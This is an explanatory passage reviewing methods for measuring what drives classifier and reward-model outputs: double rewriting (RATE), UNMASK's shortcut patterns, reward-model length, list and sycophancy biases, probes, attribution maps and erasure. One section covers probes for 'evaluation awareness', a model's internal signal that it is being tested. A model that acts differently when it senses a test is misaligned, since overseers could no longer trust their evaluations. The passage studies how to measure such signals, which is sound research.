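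Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, dealt with imperfect generators by asking people to rate what had changed. They studied classifiers that label faces as male or female. On portraits of members of parliament from Scandinavia and Africa, the classifiers made the most errors on dark-skinned women, as an earlier study had found for three commercial systems. But almost none of the light-skinned women in these portraits had short hair, so skin colour and hair length were correlated.

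The researchers then generated grids of artificial faces that varied in skin tone, hair length and other attributes. They used human ratings of each face to adjust for unintended changes. The portraits had suggested biases related to gender and skin tone, but the experiment pointed to gender, hair length, age and facial hair.

These results concern error rates rather than confidence, and the experiment doesn't overturn the finding that dark-skinned women in the portraits were misclassified more often. It does affect how a developer might reduce those errors, since adding short-haired women to the training data may help more than adding dark-skinned women with the same range of hairstyles. The evidence against an effect of skin colour depends on the generator, whose training data were mostly light-skinned faces.

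### Rewriting a text twice

Language models can now produce edited texts cheaply, but they usually change more than they were asked to. Reber and colleagues developed a correction for this problem, called RATE, and tested it mainly on reward models. Unlike a classifier's probabilities, a reward model's scores are not limited to the range from 0 to 1.

Only differences between rewards have a clear meaning. In the standard model, which Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, also use, the probability that response 1 is preferred to response 2 is

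$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}},$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are their rewards. A lead of 2 points corresponds to a probability of 0.88, whether the rewards are 5 and 3 or −5 and −7.

One rewrite isn't enough to isolate a property's effect, because it can change other properties too. Reber and colleagues took a film review in which they had planted typos. It began with "It" and received a reward of −7.6. They asked GPT-4o to make the review start with a consonant and change nothing else. The new version began with "Great", but GPT-4o had also fixed the typos, and the reward rose to −5.6. Comparing the two versions suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points, but the typo fixes may explain some or all of that difference.

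RATE uses the language model to rewrite the text again, restoring the original property. The second rewrite began with "It" and had no typos, and its reward was also −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero, which is surely right, since the first letter of a review should not affect its reward.

The reasoning can be written out for any property $W$. Let $Z$ stand for everything the rewriter leaves alone, such as the topic, and $E$ for everything it may disturb, such as spelling. Suppose the reward is a sum of two parts:

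$$R = f(W, Z) + g(E).$$

For a text that has the property, one rewrite gives

$$f(1, Z) - f(0, Z) + g(E) - g(E'),$$

where $E'$ is the state of the spelling and so on after rewriting. The last two terms are the effect of the tidying. With two rewrites, the comparison becomes

$$f(1, Z) - f(0, Z) + g(E'') - g(E').$$

Both texts have now been through the rewriter, so the last two terms cancel on average.

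This assumes that the rewriter's side effects are the same whether it adds or removes the property, and that they change the reward by the same amount whether or not the text has the property. Reber and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, RATE's estimate is correct on average and gets more precise as the number of texts grows.

### Testing the correction

Reber and colleagues added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel and varied how many words had typos. The true effect of the first letter should have stayed near zero. But as the typos increased, the difference in means and the single-rewrite estimate became more negative, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

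A simple case shows how the first two estimates go wrong. Suppose half the reviews start with a vowel, only those reviews have typos, and typos lower the score by 2 points, while the opening vowel itself has no effect. The difference in means is −2. A single rewrite gives −2 for the vowel reviews, because it fixes their typos, and 0 for the others, which had no typos to fix. The average is −1. In a balanced dataset like this, a single rewrite removes only half of the error caused by anything the rewriter corrects.

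The other main test used a classifier that estimates how likely a text is to be positive. Its score should depend little on length. Reber and colleagues drew 11 sets of film reviews in which length was increasingly correlated with sentiment. In the first set, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long. In the last, all the positive reviews were long and all the negative ones were short. They report 9,374 reviews per set, though the counts in their appendix add up to about 9,148.

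The difference in mean score between long and short reviews grew steadily across these sets, as the formula for the coloured bars predicts. If the classifier gave positive reviews a mean score of 0.95 and negative ones 0.05, a set in which 75% of positive reviews and 25% of negative ones were long would show an apparent length effect of 0.45. RATE's estimate stayed near zero throughout. The single-rewrite estimate was also close to zero but became slightly more negative as the correlation grew. The rewrites mostly preserved sentiment, so even one removed most of the confounding.

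The last set had no long negative reviews to compare with the short ones, so adjustment would have been impossible. Rewriting still worked because an editing method can create the missing combinations.

In a third test, the researchers varied the correlation between helpfulness and complexity and scored the responses with a reward model. The difference in means for helpfulness grew with the correlation, while the rewriting estimates stayed nearly constant. This result is weaker evidence because the true effect was unknown, and a rewriter that made the same mistake in every dataset would also give a constant estimate.

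### Rewriting errors that don't cancel

Rewriting twice can't remove side effects that occur in only one direction. In one of the paper's examples, the original text listed what a criminal justice degree is able to provide. Asked to make the text negative, GPT-4o changed "able" to "unable", which made the list false as well as negative. The reward fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when GPT-4o made the text positive again. RATE would count the whole difference between the two rewrites as an effect of sentiment, although the reward may have fallen because the statement was false.

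The property also has to make sense for the text. When Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite a neutral question about folding clothes as positive and then as negative, the result was a question about folding them so that they are "annoyingly the same size". They read samples to look for such cases and used only datasets where the property was consistently well defined. *RewardExplainer* (2026), another method for explaining reward models, automatically checks whether a property applies to a response before rewriting it. It also uses two language models to grade how well each rewrite changes the property and preserves the rest.

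UNMASK, discussed below, compares each original with a single rewrite, so its estimates can include the effect of tidying, which RATE is meant to cancel. A sham edit, in which the language model rewrites each text but keeps the property, would show how much tidying alone changes the score.

### How much reward models favour length

In practice, these corrections matter most for length, because people often complain that reward models favour long answers. Reber and colleagues compared RATE with the difference in means on several leading reward models. The difference in means gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, but smaller ones for sentiment.

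In one example from the paper's appendix, a short, carelessly typed answer about video games had a reward of 0.117. Lengthening it raised the reward to 0.155, but shortening it again lowered the reward only to 0.147, so most of the gain came from something other than length, perhaps the better writing. Across the appendix's eight randomly chosen examples for length, a single rewrite gives an average effect of 0.019 and RATE gives 0.002. Eight texts are far too few to estimate the effect, but they show how much the second rewrite can change the result.

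The company NCSOFT released a reward model intended to correct several biases of an earlier model, including a preference for length. RATE estimates suggested that the new model reduced this preference less than the difference in means implied, and that it might penalise complexity.

Reber and colleagues conclude that length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation, but later studies suggest that this is too strong as a general claim. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports length bias in five more recent reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues used the same double-rewriting procedure and found that models preferred the more verbose version of an answer 60.1% of the time. That figure isn't strong evidence by itself, because the standard error with 100 questions is about 5 percentage points.

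The studies also changed length in different ways. Reber and colleagues asked for a longer answer, which could include new information, while Bharadwaj and colleagues wanted extra words that added little. A reward model could respond differently to these changes, so there may be no single "effect of length".

The evidence for a preference for lists is much clearer. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time. In a sample of the models' training data, people had chosen the structured answer in 65.5% of the pairs where only one answer was structured. The training pairs also differed in accuracy, detail and much else, which would have weakened the link between structure and choice, so the difference between the two figures doesn't show that training amplified the human preference. When people judged the edited pairs, they mostly agreed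 with the reward models about structure but disagreed far more about jargon and vagueness.

In the same study, the amount of a property correlated at +0.36 with the reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's choices, averaged over five properties. Because these correlations were computed on edited pairs, they are much less open to confounding than correlations from natural inputs.

### From patterns in the data to effects on the model

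A property's effect on a model can be compared with two correlations, one between the property and the correct labels in a dataset, and one between the property and the model's predictions. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, tested for both correlations before editing anything.

Their main experiment used MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with the same three labels as SNLI (follows, contradicts or neither). They tested two language models trained on this task, BERT and its successor RoBERTa. GPT-4o read 5,000 unlabeled examples and proposed surface patterns that might predict the label, each written as a short program that checks whether a pair has it.

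| Stage | Patterns remaining |
|---|---|
| Proposed by GPT-4o | 625 |
| Duplicates removed | 395 |
| Programs checked and repaired | 301 |
| Overlapping patterns merged | 172 |
| Selected for association with the correct label | 10 |
| Associated with the model's predictions | 10 for BERT, 10 for RoBERTa |
| Confirmed by editing | 9 for BERT, 6 for RoBERTa |

Each of the ten patterns had to have a statistically significant association with a label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part. The researchers measured the strength of the association with the *odds ratio*, which divides the odds of a label when the pattern is present by the odds when it is absent. For example, 83% of pairs with "always", "all" or "every" in the first sentence and "never", "none" or "no" in the second were contradictions, which gives odds of about 4.9. The odds for other pairs were about 0.5, so the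 odds ratio was 10.

The next test checked whether each pattern was associated with the model's predictions, using only pairs for which the pattern suggested the wrong label. If BERT unusually often labels pairs with a negation word as contradictions when they aren't, it may be relying on the negation. This is a better test than a raw correlation because the correct label can't explain the result. All ten patterns showed the association for both models.

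In the final stage, GPT-4o rewrote each sentence pair to remove the pattern but keep the correct label. A program checked that the pattern was gone, and another language model labelled the new pair without being told the intended answer. A human reviewer audited 50 accepted pairs and judged that 45 had kept their label. Ravuru and Srivastava counted a pattern as confirmed if removing it lowered the probability of the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average, with a p-value below 0.01.

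Five of the ten patterns show the range of results:

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Reported shift (points) | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Follows | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long | Neither | 3.26 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation word in second sentence | Contradicts | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both |
| Absolute words with opposite meanings | Contradicts | 8.05 | −10.1 | BERT only |
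| "Always" or similar, then "never" or similar | Contradicts | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

The association with predictions was misleading for one pattern in BERT and four in RoBERTa. The three patterns that affected only BERT moved RoBERTa's scores by less than 3 points. Both models were trained on the same data, so the data alone couldn't have shown which model relied on these patterns.

### The pattern with an odds ratio of 10

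The most strongly associated pattern seems to affect neither model. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a high odds ratio doesn't guarantee that a model relies on a pattern. They are right in general, but this pattern is a poor example.

The test used only 27 edited pairs. Its mean shift of −7.4 points was almost as large as the −7.9 for negation words, which the researchers counted as confirmed because they had 421 pairs. A rough 95% confidence interval for the smaller test runs from −17 to +2 points. The researchers acknowledge that the test had little power (0.34) but still consider the result consistent with no reliance, though it is equally consistent with a large effect.

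There is also a logical reason to doubt the null result. Every pair with this pattern has "never", "none" or "no" in its second sentence, so it also has the negation pattern that BERT does rely on. The edits normally removed all the listed patterns in a pair together, as in an example about temples in Nepal where a single edit removed four. Removing the pattern with an odds ratio of 10 would therefore usually have removed a negation too, so the expected shift is about 7 or 8 points.

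Removing patterns together causes the opposite problem for the confirmed ones, because it can overstate each pattern's effect. If an edit removes four patterns and the score falls by 10 points, the full 10 points are attributed to each pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore describe their shifts as upper limits on each pattern's own contribution, so the nine patterns confirmed on BERT can't be counted as nine separate effects.

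The full set of ten patterns gives better evidence that a pattern's association with a label poorly predicts the size of its effect. The Spearman correlation between a pattern's odds ratio and the size of its shift is about −0.30. The pattern's frequency among pairs with its associated label is a better predictor, with a correlation of about 0.72. A model has more opportunity to learn a weak clue that appears in most examples than a strong one that appears in 1% of them. Both correlations are imprecise because they come from only ten overlapping patterns.

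The researchers also ran the early stages on human ratings of chatbot responses. In one group of questions, responses of more than 300 words were much more likely to be the rejected ones, with an odds ratio of 6.39. This analysis involved no reward model, although the researchers describe such findings as recovering known biases of reward models. It shows which responses were rated better in the dataset, and a model trained on other data might score responses differently.

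### Where correlation and editing agreed

The correlational and causal estimates agreed much better on a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or non-toxic. Ravuru and Srivastava again selected ten patterns, including religious terms, names of ethnic groups and frequent use of "you". All ten were associated with the predictions of both BERT and RoBERTa, and editing the comments confirmed that all ten affected both models. Removing them lowered the toxicity score by 24 to 67 points. When the researchers removed one pattern at a time, they still confirmed an effect on BERT for every pattern except interjections (p = 0.068).

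When the methods agree, they show that a model relies on a property, but not that it is wrong to do so. Removing words such as "idiot" and "stupid" caused the largest shift, and insults are part of what makes a comment toxic. A toxicity score that falls when someone removes the name of a religion is more worrying.

On the sentence pairs, the three patterns that measure shared words had the largest effects, and researchers already suspected that models relied on this kind of overlap. Correlation was useful here for finding candidate patterns. Editing then showed how much they mattered, and that RoBERTa was less sensitive than BERT to some of them.

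### Why sentiment words seemed to have no effect

Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using IMDB, a set of full-length reviews, and SST-2, a set of short extracts. The selected patterns were sentiment words, such as "terrible", "worst" and "excellent", with average odds ratios of about 5. They had enough examples to test eight patterns on IMDB and five on SST-2. Surprisingly, editing confirmed none of them, and the average shifts were only −0.67 points on IMDB and −0.26 points on SST-2.

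The researchers expected this outcome and treat it as a success for their method. They write that sentiment words aren't misleading shortcuts, because the words express the correct label. That justifies not calling the words *spurious*, but it doesn't explain why removing them had no effect. If BERT uses "terrible" to recognise a negative review, the score should depend on that word, even though it is a legitimate clue. Elsewhere they suggest that models have "learned to ignore" these words, which would be very odd for a sentiment classifier.

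Redundancy is a more likely explanation. Suppose a negative review contains five negative words, and each adds 2 to the log-odds of "negative", for a total of 10 and a score of 0.99995. Removing one word lowers the log-odds to 8 and the score to 0.9997, a drop of about 0.03 percentage points. The classifier in this example relies only on negative words, yet the test would suggest that none of them matters. The average IMDB review has 231 tokens, which is long enough for such repetition.

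The editing rule creates more redundancy. An accepted edit had to keep the review's sentiment, so after removing "terrible" from a short negative review, GPT-4o had to express the same opinion another way, and the instructions ruled out simply swapping in a synonym. Both versions therefore contain good evidence of a negative opinion. A small shift in confidence between them shows that BERT didn't need that particular word, but not whether it uses words of that kind.

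Another result in the same paper fits this explanation. When the researchers used a method called LEACE to erase the information associated with the eight IMDB patterns from BERT's internal representations, its accuracy on IMDB fell from 92% to 72%. They reasonably caution that this erased more than the individual words, and it may have removed much of BERT's information about sentiment in general. Still, a 20-point drop is hard to explain if BERT used none of what these words convey.

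Redundancy also affects image experiments, as with the model for which either a wooden bench or a beach was enough. For sentiment, one remedy is to remove *all* the sentiment words at once, though the text may then no longer keep its label. Another is to add a single word to a neutral sentence, where nothing else reveals the writer's opinion. Recording log-odds instead of probabilities would also help, because in the five-word example removing one word lowers the log-odds from 10 to 8 but changes the probability only in the fourth decimal place.

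## From an effect on the output to use inside the model

Even a perfectly controlled edit shows only that a property affects the score, not how the model processes it. Suppose adding noise to a set of photos lowers a classifier's mean confidence from 0.95 to 0.75. The noise may have broken up the edges that the classifier uses to recognise shapes. Or the classifier may contain a feature that tracks noise, and later layers may use that feature to lower confidence. Noise may also disturb every internal feature a little, so no single one explains the drop.

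These explanations predict different behaviour on new images. A classifier with a noise-tracking feature might lose confidence on a sharp photo of sand if the grains activate that feature, even though the edges are intact.

*HOLE* (2025) found signs of widespread disturbance. In one layer of an image network, clean CIFAR-10 photos formed 33 clusters, while photos with the strongest noise formed 128. Each cluster still contained mostly one class, but photos of the same class were spread across many clusters. *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?* (2026) provides some support for noise-tracking features. It describes a system for diagnosing robot failures that uses features from a general-purpose image encoder to estimate which kinds of corruption are present in each frame. This works only if the features carry information about corruption, though a classifier built on the same encoder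 might still ignore that information.

### Decodable information and used information

A *linear probe* tests whether information is present in a layer's activations, the list of numbers $h$ that the layer produces for an input. It computes a weighted sum,

$$s(h) = w \cdot h + b,$$

with $w$ and $b$ chosen so that $s$ is high for inputs that have a property and low for the rest. If the probe also works on new inputs, the property is *decodable* from that layer. The model *uses* the information only if changing it inside the model would change the output.

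A layer could contain two numbers, one for ear shape and one for noise, followed by a final step that uses only the first. A probe could decode noise perfectly from that layer, but changing the noise number would not change the confidence score.

Real networks can also carry information whose effects partly cancel. Shu (2026), in *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, changed the background texture of photos and followed the change through image classifiers. He split the units before the output into those with positive and those with negative weights. If the two groups change the output by $t_+$ and $t_-$, the ratio

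$$R = \frac{(t_+ + t_-)^2}{t_+^2 + t_-^2}$$

falls below 1 when they pull in opposite directions. For example, contributions of +3 and −2 leave a net change of only 1, and $R$ is 0.08.

In a pet photo classifier, blurring the images lowered this ratio from 0.906 to 0.619, so the cancellation became stronger. But the background signal grew in absolute terms, and accuracy fell from 87.6% to 25.9%. Blur therefore both removed detail from the animal and changed how the network handled the background.

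### What a probe's score measures

An accurate probe may not measure only the property it is named after. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, shows this with two scores. Let $T$ be 1 for inputs that have the target property and 0 for the rest, and let $N$ do the same for a *nuisance*, another property that tends to occur with the target. The scores are

$$s_1 = T \quad \text{and} \quad s_2 = T + \alpha N, \quad 0 < \alpha < 1.$$

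If $\alpha$ is 0.5, $s_2$ is 1 or 1.5 for inputs with the target and 0 or 0.5 for inputs without it. Both scores therefore separate the classes perfectly, with an AUC of 1, but only $s_2$ changes when someone edits just the nuisance.

Klein's test makes this kind of edit and measures

$$\text{CF}_N = \frac{\text{mean change in score when only } N \text{ changes}}{\text{mean score gap between } T=1 \text{ and } T=0}.$$

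This gives 0 and $\alpha$ for the two scores above. A value of 1 would mean that editing the nuisance moves the score as far as changing the target does.

He trained probes on activations from two language models, using texts in which target and nuisance matched 90% of the time. Two other language models checked whether each edit had changed only the nuisance, and he kept the edits that both accepted. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probes that were statistically equivalent to the most accurate one gave these results:

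| Target | Nuisance | Best AUC | Range of $\text{CF}_N$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of a restaurant's service | Opinion of its food | 0.966 | 0.54 to 0.83 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.998 | 0.09 to 0.42 |
| Negative product review | First-person wording | 0.993 | 0.11 to 0.22 |
| Negative product review | Negation | 0.992 | 0.03 to 0.12 |

Placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms, typically moved the scores by only 0.01 to 0.06. A probe's accuracy was a poor guide to its sensitivity to the nuisance, and the rank correlation between the two ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across settings.

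The probe's training data caused most of the problem. First-person wording is unrelated to sentiment in ordinary reviews, but probes responded to it when the two were correlated in Klein's training sample. When he trained on uncorrelated data, the average shift mostly disappeared, although food edits still changed the service scores of individual restaurant reviews. A noise probe trained on natural photos may likewise partly detect cats if most of the noisy photos show cats.

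The edits are the weakest part of the evidence. The two judges often disagreed and jointly accepted only 41% of the restaurant edits, so the accepted ones may be unrepresentative. Klein also says that his test concerns what a score tracks in the text, not how the language model uses that information.

### The same concept with different prompts

The examples a researcher uses to define a property can matter as much as the model. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied probes for "evaluation awareness", an internal signal that a prompt is part of a test. Researchers usually build such a probe by taking the mean activations on prompts that announce a test and subtracting the mean on prompts that resemble ordinary use, which gives a direction in activation space.

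Noël wrote six wordings of each kind and combined them into 36 pairs, keeping the task text identical. He then measured how well the direction from each pair separated test questions from real user requests in four Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. The correlation between this separation and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 across the pairs, with 21 positive values and 15 negative. Changing only the wording of the ordinary-use prompts moved it from +0.94 to −0.82. Two published studies that had disagreed about the sign both reported results within this range.

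The directions also differed between wordings. Two directions built from the same wording but different questions had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means identical. For different wordings, the similarity was 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Four models are very few for a correlation, but both signs also appeared in two other model families.

In a further check, Noël rebuilt one study's directions with the labels scrambled, so that they carried no information about testing. Their scores still reached 70% to 116% of the published values, which casts doubt on what the published scores measured. Anyone using a probe to explain a confidence correlation should run the same check. Building a noise probe from several kinds of noise would also be sensible, since a direction fitted to random pixel noise may not match one fitted to film grain.

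### Features behind the probe and features behind the output

Even a well-built probe may depend on features that hardly affect the output. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, approximated part of a language model with *sparse features*, only a few of which are active on any input. For each prompt, they traced which features contributed to a probe's score and which contributed to the next token. They then removed the features that appeared in only one of the two traces, or those that appeared in both. In Gemma-2-2B, the results for two probes were as follows:

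| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Probe only | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Output only | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| Shared | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

Removing the probe-only features cut the toxicity score by more than half without changing any next token. Palit and colleagues conclude that the circuits that encode a concept are separate from those that generate text, but their results for truthfulness are much weaker. The shared features matter more there, and in a second model, Llama-3.2-1B, removing the probe-only features left the truthfulness score unchanged.

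The experiment measured the output only by whether the most likely token changed, so the toxicity features might still have affected the model's confidence in that token.

Tracing the features can also show that a probe's name is misleading. The most informative feature for the sentiment probe appeared in 87 of 100 cases and responded almost equally to positive and negative texts. The researchers suggest that this feature detects the type of text rather than the opinion.

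### Attribution maps

Researchers often support a correlation with an *attribution map*, which rates each pixel's importance to the model's prediction. If photos with a watermark get higher "dog" scores and the map highlights the watermark, the two results seem to confirm each other. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira et al., 2026) tested whether such maps distinguish a watermark that a model has learned as a cue from one that merely stands out.

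The experiment used 4,800 cat photos and 4,800 dog photos to train networks in three settings. In the first, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each class had it, and in the third no photo did. The first group of networks learned to use the watermark, since their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it became equally common in both classes.

The researchers then applied five attribution methods to the same test photos with and without the watermark. They divided the average importance of pixels in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. This ratio was around 2 with the watermark and around 1 without it, however the network had been trained. Across all three settings, the presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio. Whether the network had been trained on class-linked or balanced watermarks explained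 only 2% to 3%.

The watermark received even more importance in networks trained without watermarks than in networks that had learned it as a cue. An edge-detecting filter that doesn't use the network produced similar maps. Some methods were also sensitive to how the software stored the image. When Clark and colleagues made high numbers stand for dark pixels instead of bright ones, three of the five methods gave the watermark's area less importance with the watermark than without it, although the networks classified about as well as before. One of the three did this only for networks trained on images with watermarks.

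A second experiment varied the lightness of whole images, using 15,000 animal photos and 15,000 vehicle photos. Four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in brighter images, whether or not lightness had been a cue in training.

High importance in the balanced setting isn't necessarily an error. A network may use the watermark's pixels to infer what lies underneath, much as the classifier with two measurements used one to correct the other. The researchers also took absolute values, which discarded information that might have helped separate the settings, namely whether a pixel raised or lowered the score. But a map that looks nearly the same whether or not the watermark was a cue can't confirm a correlation. A useful control is to make the same map for a network trained without the cue.

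### Removing a property from the activations

Intervening on activations tests use more directly. If a score correlates with length because the model uses an internal representation of length, removing that representation should weaken the correlation. The simplest method removes one direction $p$, scaled to length 1:

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p.$$

If the output is a weighted sum $w \cdot h$, removing the component of $h$ along the property's direction, a unit vector $p$, changes the output by $-(w \cdot p)(p \cdot h)$. When $w \cdot p$ is zero, the output does not change, even if a probe can easily decode the property.

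Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues made this kind of test well known in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They removed grammatical information from the language model BERT and measured how well it still predicted words. A probe had 85% accuracy at detecting whether a word started a phrase, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. But removing this information left word prediction accuracy at 94%. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal, though six is too few for a precise estimate.

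Their removal method trained a probe, deleted its direction, and repeated this until no probe worked, which could take hundreds of deletions. To check for general damage, they also deleted equally many random directions. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the tests and compared the original method with LEACE, which deletes far fewer directions. BERT's accuracy before any removal was 94.1%:

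| Property removed | Original method | Random control | LEACE | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Detailed part of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Broad part of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

For the first two properties, the original method did less damage than random deletion, so its results are not evidence that BERT used those properties. It had deleted more than 760 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional representation of each word. LEACE gave smaller but more convincing effects.

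Both studies also put the correct grammatical labels back and retrained the last step. After LEACE, accuracy rose to almost 97%, above the original 94.1%. This shows that the labels can make up for the loss, but the retrained model may use them differently from how the original did.

*One Bias After Another* found length bias in five reward models and tested the correlation between length and reward by changing activations. The researchers took correct answers to maths questions, averaging 171 words, and had a language model expand them to an average of 477. They used the difference in mean activations between the long and short versions as a length direction. They removed this direction just before the step that computes the reward, then measured the correlation on a separate benchmark.

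For an older model based on DeBERTa, the Spearman correlation fell from 0.611 to 0.067. This is good evidence that most of the correlation depended on that direction, although expanding an answer changes more than its length. Average benchmark accuracy across the five models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%, so removing the direction did little harm to general performance.

*One Bias After Another* classes a newer model, Skywork-Llama-8B, among those that penalise wordiness when correctness is held fixed. Yet the model's reward had a correlation of +0.267 with length, the wrong sign for a penalty, perhaps because longer answers in the benchmark also tended to be better. Removing the length direction raised the correlation to 0.305, as one would expect if the direction carried a penalty.

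Removal worked less well for sycophancy, the tendency to favour answers that agree with the user. The researchers couldn't reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems.

### What else the removal changes

Erasing a property can remove its correlation with the output even if the model never used the property. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) explains that LEACE gives every weighted sum of the activations the same mean for inputs with and without the property. Applying LEACE just before the logits therefore makes their Pearson correlation with the property zero, whatever caused the correlation. Their Spearman correlation may remain nonzero, because equal means don't guarantee equal average ranks.

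Suppose the classifier that told cats from dogs by ear shape has a single number in its last layer, 1 for cats and 0 for dogs. If 80% of cat photos and 20% of dog photos are noisy, this number averages 0.8 on noisy photos and 0.2 on clean ones. LEACE can equalise the two means only by making the number constant. This removes the correlation with noise, but it also removes the classifier's ability to tell cats from dogs, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the classifier depended on noise.

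Estimating the direction from counterfactual pairs avoids this mistake. Adding noise to a photo of a cat leaves the ear-shape number at 1, so this method would find no noise direction to remove. *One Bias After Another* applied the same principle by comparing long and short answers to the same question.

The problem also affects larger studies. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) tested 63 measurable properties of brain recordings, such as the power in different frequency bands, in three models and five clinical tasks. The property was decodable in 847 of the 945 combinations. In 648 of those, removing it lowered performance more than removing random directions did, and the other 199 had no confirmed effect. But if a property differs between patients and healthy people, removing it also removes information about the diagnosis. Many of the properties were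 also strongly correlated, so the 648 can't count as separate instances of use.

How much removing one feature damages another depends on the angle between their directions. According to *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), if the directions have cosine $\rho$, removing one shortens the other to $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ of its length. At a cosine of 0.8, the other keeps 60% of its length.

Erasing information from a model can damage other information, and the erased information can reappear in later layers. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) erased a measure of an object's spatial extent, but one processing step later a probe could decode it almost as well as before. The erasure also weakened a probe for redshift, which astronomers use to estimate distance. The variation it explained fell from 91.8% to 86.5%, compared with 90.8% after a control erasure. If a score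 doesn't change after an erasure, later layers may have recovered the information.

For some properties, it isn't clear what removal means. *LIBERTy* (2026) applies LEACE only to properties that can be absent, such as a medical symptom, and not to properties such as gender or occupation. Similarly, noise can be absent, but every photo has some level of brightness and every text has some length.

### Restoring a property

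A researcher can also copy information from another input instead of deleting it, as Che and Li suggest. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a version for probes, in which the researcher takes the part of the activations that a probe reads on one input and inserts it into the model's run on another. If the output shifts accordingly, the model uses something in that part.

For noise, the two inputs can be the clean and noisy versions of the same photo. Suppose confidence is 0.95 on the clean version and 0.75 on the noisy one. If copying only the clean values of the edge features into the noisy run raises confidence to 0.93, most of the drop depends on those features. If copying only the clean value of the noise-tracking feature raises confidence as much, the classifier probably uses that feature to lower its confidence. If confidence recovers only when a large share of all the features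 is copied, the noise is more likely to be disrupting the model's features in general.

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a related design that edits both the input and the model's internal activations. It blurs the part of an image where a feature is most active, blurs randomly chosen regions as a control, and separately suppresses the feature itself. It records the true class's score and the confidence in the original prediction. A copying experiment needs a similar control, in which the researcher copies the same number of randomly chosen features. Even with that control, combining clean edge features with otherwise noisy activations may put the classifier in a state that it never reaches on a real photo.
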